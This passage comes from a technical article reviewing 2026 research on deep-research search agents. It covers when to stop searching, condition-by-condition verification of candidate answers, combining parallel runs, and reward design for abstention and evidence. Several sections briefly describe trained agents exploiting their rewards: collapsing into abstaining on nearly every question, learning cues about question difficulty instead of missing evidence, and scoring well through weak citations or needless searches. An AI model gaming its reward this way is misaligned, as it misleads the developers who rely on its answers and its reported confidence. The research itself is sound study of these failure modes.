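Feedback helped Search-R1 on all three sets, most on 2Wiki, where its reasoning most often relied on irrelevant documents. The feedback lowered ReAct's accuracy on two of the three. The paper attributes this to ReAct's format, which mixes the feedback with the retrieved text and requires the agent to turn the feedback into an action of a fixed form. False alarms may also have contributed, since telling an agent to reconsider a sound claim can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

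## Changes that make agents check, prune and disclose

GraphRail's feedback helped one agent and hurt another, so developers need to test a change on the agent that will use it. Some fixes, such as safely shortening tool results or naming the authoritative file, give the model better evidence. An agent with good evidence can still stop too early or skip a check, and fixing that means changing its procedure or training.

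### Stopping or redirecting a search

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain by continuing to search. After each search, they asked a copy of the run for its answer while the original run continued. On BrowseComp-Plus, five of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy within several searches. Later searches mostly returned documents the agent had already seen.

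The researchers then added a controller, RAAC, which calculates four signals after each search:

- Coverage: the share of the question's conditions that the evidence satisfies, with half credit for partial evidence.
- Novelty: the share of the latest results that are new to the agent.
- Query diversity: how much the latest query differs from the one before.
- Similarity to the question: a low value warns that the search is drifting off topic.

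Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the signals to decide whether to let the agent continue, stop it and request an answer, or intervene. When it intervenes, it explains why the search is stuck and writes a very different query.

| Agent | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with RAAC | Searches, alone | Searches, with RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
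| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |

(BrowseComp-Plus.)

On average, accuracy rose by 3 points and the agents made 14 fewer searches. The controller added about 10% to the agents' reasoning and retrieval time. Some weaker agents may have gained because Sonnet 4.5 wrote better queries than they did. That can't explain the gains for WebWeaver and ReAct, which already ran on Sonnet 4.5, although of those two gains only WebWeaver's was statistically significant.

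Stopping early can also make an agent miss relevant documents. Among the runs that the controller stopped, 35% found more gold documents than the same agent had found without it, but 18% found fewer. On another collection, NeuCLIR, the controller halved AgentCPM-Explore's searches, and the share of gold documents the agent found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. An agent compiling a list could miss items in the same way.

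Without the novelty signal, GLM-4.7 made only 14.7 searches and its accuracy fell to 26.9%, below its accuracy with no controller. A model that stops searching when the evidence seems to cover the question therefore risks stopping too early.

#### A stricter test of coverage

*HALT* also relies on coverage but checks it claim by claim. Before the search, a small model lists the claims the answer will need, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. After each search, a trained verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match. The search ends when every claim has a match.

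The tests gave small agents questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue. The agents were built on Qwen2.5, an old model family. The agent with 3 billion parameters usually kept searching until it reached its limit of eight searches. HALT cut its searches by 17% on 2Wiki, 18% on HotpotQA and 2% on MuSiQue, with no sign of a meaningful loss of accuracy.

The 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of the questions, depending on the set, at least one claim had no match. When the harness made it continue on those questions, its accuracy across each full set rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2Wiki and 3.6 on MuSiQue.

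Most of HALT's accuracy gain probably came from searching longer. On the HotpotQA questions that HALT flagged, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3% when the agent continued until every claim had a match or it ran out of searches, and to 31.1% when it always used all eight searches. HALT helped by identifying which runs needed more searching and when they could stop.

In a test on 100 questions, HALT cut the average time per question by 14% but increased token use, because the verifier's reading added more tokens than the skipped searches saved. It also rarely stops a search on a large collection. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, HALT found a match for every claim on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6% with a small set of passages. The agent answered 39.1% of those fully matched questions correctly, compared with 10.9% of all questions, so most of the fully matched answers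 were still wrong.

Neither method checks whether a list is complete. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) comes closer by treating a list question as a table and sending agents to fill the empty cells. Its item-level F1 on WideSearch, a test of such questions, was 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best alternative, and most of the gain was in recall. But a table shows gaps only in the rows it already has, so it wouldn't show that Torvania was missing.

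### Testing each candidate against each condition

A table like this can also be used as a final check. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a question into conditions and have a model look for evidence that a candidate answer meets each one. The model labels each condition supported, contradicted or not found.

For the vaccination question, the check would give the following table. The last row is an addition to their method and covers the countries that the data tool found but did not return.

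| Candidate | 1 to 2 million people | Life expectancy of 75 or more | Measles rate of 85% or more in 2023 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlenia | supported | supported | supported (94%) | keep |
| Belmora | supported | supported | supported (89%) | keep |
| Cardova | supported | supported | supported (91%) | keep |
| Dorrin | supported | supported | contradicted (81%) | drop |
| Fenmark | supported | supported | not found | open its measles page |
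| Rows 21 to 26 | supported | not found | not found | request the rows |

The two searches settle the open cells. Fenmark's rate is 79%, so the agent drops it. Torvania meets every condition, and the other five countries in the missing rows fall short on life expectancy. The agent now has the full gold set. Without the last row, it would have removed both wrong countries but still missed Torvania.

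#### What to do with an unresolved cell

An agent can handle a "not found" cell in three ways:

- Search again if a likely source remains unread.
- Drop the item if the question excludes items without data. The vaccination question does this, so a blank entry for 2023 in the World Bank's data rules a country out. A page that failed to load doesn't.
- List the item as unconfirmed if the agent has run out of searches and the item could still belong.

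The vaccination question allows only a comma-separated list as an answer, so the harness would have to return unconfirmed items in a separate field. The harness could fill that field directly from the table, which would be safer than relying on the agent to report what it checked.

When searches are limited, the agent should spend them on the items it is least sure how to handle. As in the earlier rule for guessing, a correct item is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\lambda$. Suppose an item belongs on the list with probability $p$, and another search would settle the question with probability $d$. The search then improves the expected value of the list by

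$$d \cdot \min\big(p,\ \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

The first term applies if the agent would otherwise leave the item out, because the search may show that the item is correct. The second applies if the agent would otherwise include the item, because the search may keep a wrong item off the list. If $\lambda = 1$, $d = 0.9$ and the agent gives Fenmark an 80% chance of passing, a search is worth 0.18. For a country with a 50% chance, it is worth 0.45.

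#### How much the check helps

Zhao and colleagues ran each agent four times per question and kept the answer with the most supported conditions. Compared with a single run, this raised average accuracy across four tests from 59.2% to 67.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 71.3% to 76.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, both since replaced by newer models.

Most of the gain came from having four answers to choose from. Picking the answer with the highest stated confidence already gave 65.8% and 75.5%, so checking the conditions added only 1.4 to 1.6 points. The check mattered more with more runs. With 16 runs on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini reached 70.0%, up from 49.5% with one, while majority voting barely improved on a single run.

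The researchers also varied the score for a "not found" label. GPT-5-mini got 60.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when the label counted as zero and 61.0% when it earned half credit. When it counted as full support, accuracy fell to 50.5%, about the same as with one run. Fenmark got onto the vaccination list through this kind of mistake.

#### Strict checks lose correct items

A verifier can also fail to find evidence that exists. Human reviewers checked 123 of the verifiers' judgments on correct candidates and found that five, about 4%, said "not found" when they should have said "supported". Such an error does little harm when the agent only has to pick the best of several answers, since a correct answer can have a condition marked "not found" and still score highest.

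This error does more harm on a list if the agent drops every item with an unresolved cell. If errors occur independently at that rate, an item with three conditions has about a 12% chance of being wrongly dropped, and one with twelve has about a 39% chance. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten correct candidates, and Zhao and colleagues mainly tested questions with one short answer. The risk is still a good reason to search again before dropping an item.

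Newer models also have trouble pruning without losing something useful. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) tested whether models could filter out stored memories that don't apply to a question. When models were allowed to wrongly reject at most 1% of the memories a question needed, GPT-5.6 Sol met the limit only by keeping every candidate.

#### A verifier needs its own evidence

Jeffries's experiments showed that a second model helps little if it reads the same incomplete text as the agent. If a verifier for the vaccination list received only the agent's note that Dorrin's rate was 88%, it would approve Dorrin too. The verifier needs the original table, including the column headings.

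A verifier may repeat the agent's reasoning even when it has access to outside sources. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) found that a verifier without specific questions to check tended to solve the whole task again and was prone to the same errors. The proposed verifier instead asks narrow questions about the likely weak points. In a test using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, its F1 for detecting wrong answers was 12% to 48% higher than with a part of it removed.

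The questions should also cover rival answers. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), the verifier approves an answer only if the evidence supports it and distinguishes it from plausible alternatives. Otherwise, it reports what is missing. The harness should give the verifier the relevant passage rather than just a link, since the agents Pagadala and colleagues tested opened the decisive page in fewer than half of their runs.

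In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. The sub-agents must cite a source for every important conclusion, because the main agent sees only their reports.

### Combining several runs

Running an agent several times produces more candidates, but lists are harder to combine than single answers. Majority voting over whole answers doesn't suit lists, because two runs can agree on nearly every item and still return different lists.

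Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, use another agent to combine the runs. This agent compares the final answers, finds where they disagree, and searches the records of the runs for the evidence behind each answer, without searching the web again. They tested this method on 150 questions from DeepSearchQA and counted an answer as correct only if its set of items was exactly right.

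| Model | One run | Most confident of eight runs | Combined from the answers alone | Combined from answers and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 32.4% | 35.3% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.3% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.4% | 64.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Access to the records added five correct answers for each of the three models compared with using the answers alone, a small but consistent gain. The aggregating agent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, so the procedure costs more than eight times as much as a single run.

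Having agents vote on each item separately takes less compute. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) ranked items by how many of three agents had found them. Compared with joining the agents' lists in order, this raised the share of questions with a correct item in first place by up to 3.5 percentage points, but it raised recall in the top 20 by less than one point.

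Voting can also remove correct items that are hard to find. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an obscure country, three independent runs have a 66% chance of finding it at least once, but only a 22% chance of finding it at least twice. A rule that keeps only items found by at least two runs would usually drop it. A better approach is to collect every item that any run found, which increases recall, and then keep only those that the evidence shows meet the conditions.

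### Training agents to find support or abstain

Training can make an agent less cautious if it rewards only correct answers. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained a small model with a reward that treated wrong answers and abstentions as equally bad. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, abstentions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a model a fixed credit for abstaining can backfire. A model trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for an abstention and 1 for a correct answer abstained on 99.9% of questions. A model that had first learned from examples of good searches didn't collapse into abstaining almost every time, but it gave fewer correct answers.

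The AWA-RL method bases the credit for abstaining on how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly. If that share is $p$, the basic credit is $1 - p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the basic credit is about 0.13 for a question the earlier version got right half the time and 0.45 for one it got right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers the credit when the model abstains too often and raises it when it abstains too rarely.

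| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

(Averages over three question sets, for the model that first learned from examples.)

AWA-RL cut wrong answers by more than a third, while correct answers fell by 2.3 points. The fixed reward cut wrong answers by about as much, but correct answers fell by 6.4 points. However, AWA-RL's credit depends on how hard a question was for the earlier model, not on what the agent has found in the current run. The agent may therefore learn to recognize hard questions rather than missing evidence.

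#### Rewards for supported conditions

Another approach is to pay more for correct answers with good evidence. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, split each training question into conditions. A condition counts only if the response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported conditions. The reward is

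$$R = R_o\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha\, \hat{R}_r)$$

Here $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of conditions that count, divided by the best share among the model's attempts at that question. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.7 without support and 1 with the best support. A wrong answer gets 0, so this reward doesn't encourage abstention.

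On BrowseComp, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 24.8% after this training, up from 20.5% before it. Training the same model on correctness alone instead lowered its score to 18.9%. The test allowed longer runs than training did.

#### Rewards for useful searches

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to give credit for each step, because a reward at the end of a run can't show which searches helped. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with the support already collected for each point in the rubric and gives credit only for what is new, so opening a second page with the same facts earns nothing. The search that found the page shares the credit.

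The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 61.7 on four tests of research reports. The same model trained only on the quality of the final report averaged 58.2, and Claude Opus 4.8 with the same tools averaged 60.2. Only one of the tests reports separate scores for factual points and reasoning, which rose by 1.5 and 6.0 respectively. The rubric scores mainly measure how much of the required content a report covers, so they don't show whether it makes fewer unsupported claims. To use this method for lists, a developer would also need to give credit for pages that rule out a candidate.

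Dr.Credit depends on good rubrics, and its training data came from *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A model that writes a rubric from the question alone may overlook what the sources contain, so DeepRubric starts from the documents. It divides a topic into smaller questions, finds evidence for each, and then writes the research task and its rubric. A second model keeps, revises or drops each task and rubric, and about 9,000 of 10,000 passed.

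An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data performed about as well as DR Tulu, a similar open model, with roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. The rubric made up 50% of the reward and citation quality only 20%, so an agent could still score well by covering many points with weak citations. Another 10% rewarded sufficient use of the search tools, which might encourage unnecessary searching.

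### More searching can reduce correct abstention

Most of the tests above use answerable questions, so they can't show whether extra searching makes an agent less likely to say that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested this on 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. On average, search raised nine models' accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

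The researchers also raised the search limit for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining when it should. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but Xie and colleagues found a similar decline in correct refusals in newer models.

The search results may explain part of the effect. Models abstained far more often when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer. Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of the documents they retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write about things nobody knows. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the added documents ranked too low in the results.

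Prompts worked better. The table gives averages for six models.

| Prompt | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| States that abstaining is allowed | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Gives examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Asks first whether the question can be answered | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Each prompt lowered accuracy by less than two points on average, but the drop was larger for some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, which lost 6.1 points when it first had to judge whether the question had an answer. Even with the best prompt, the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. A developer who adds a rule that makes an agent keep searching should therefore test it on unanswerable questions too, because the rule can improve results on answerable questions while making the agent abstain less often when it should.
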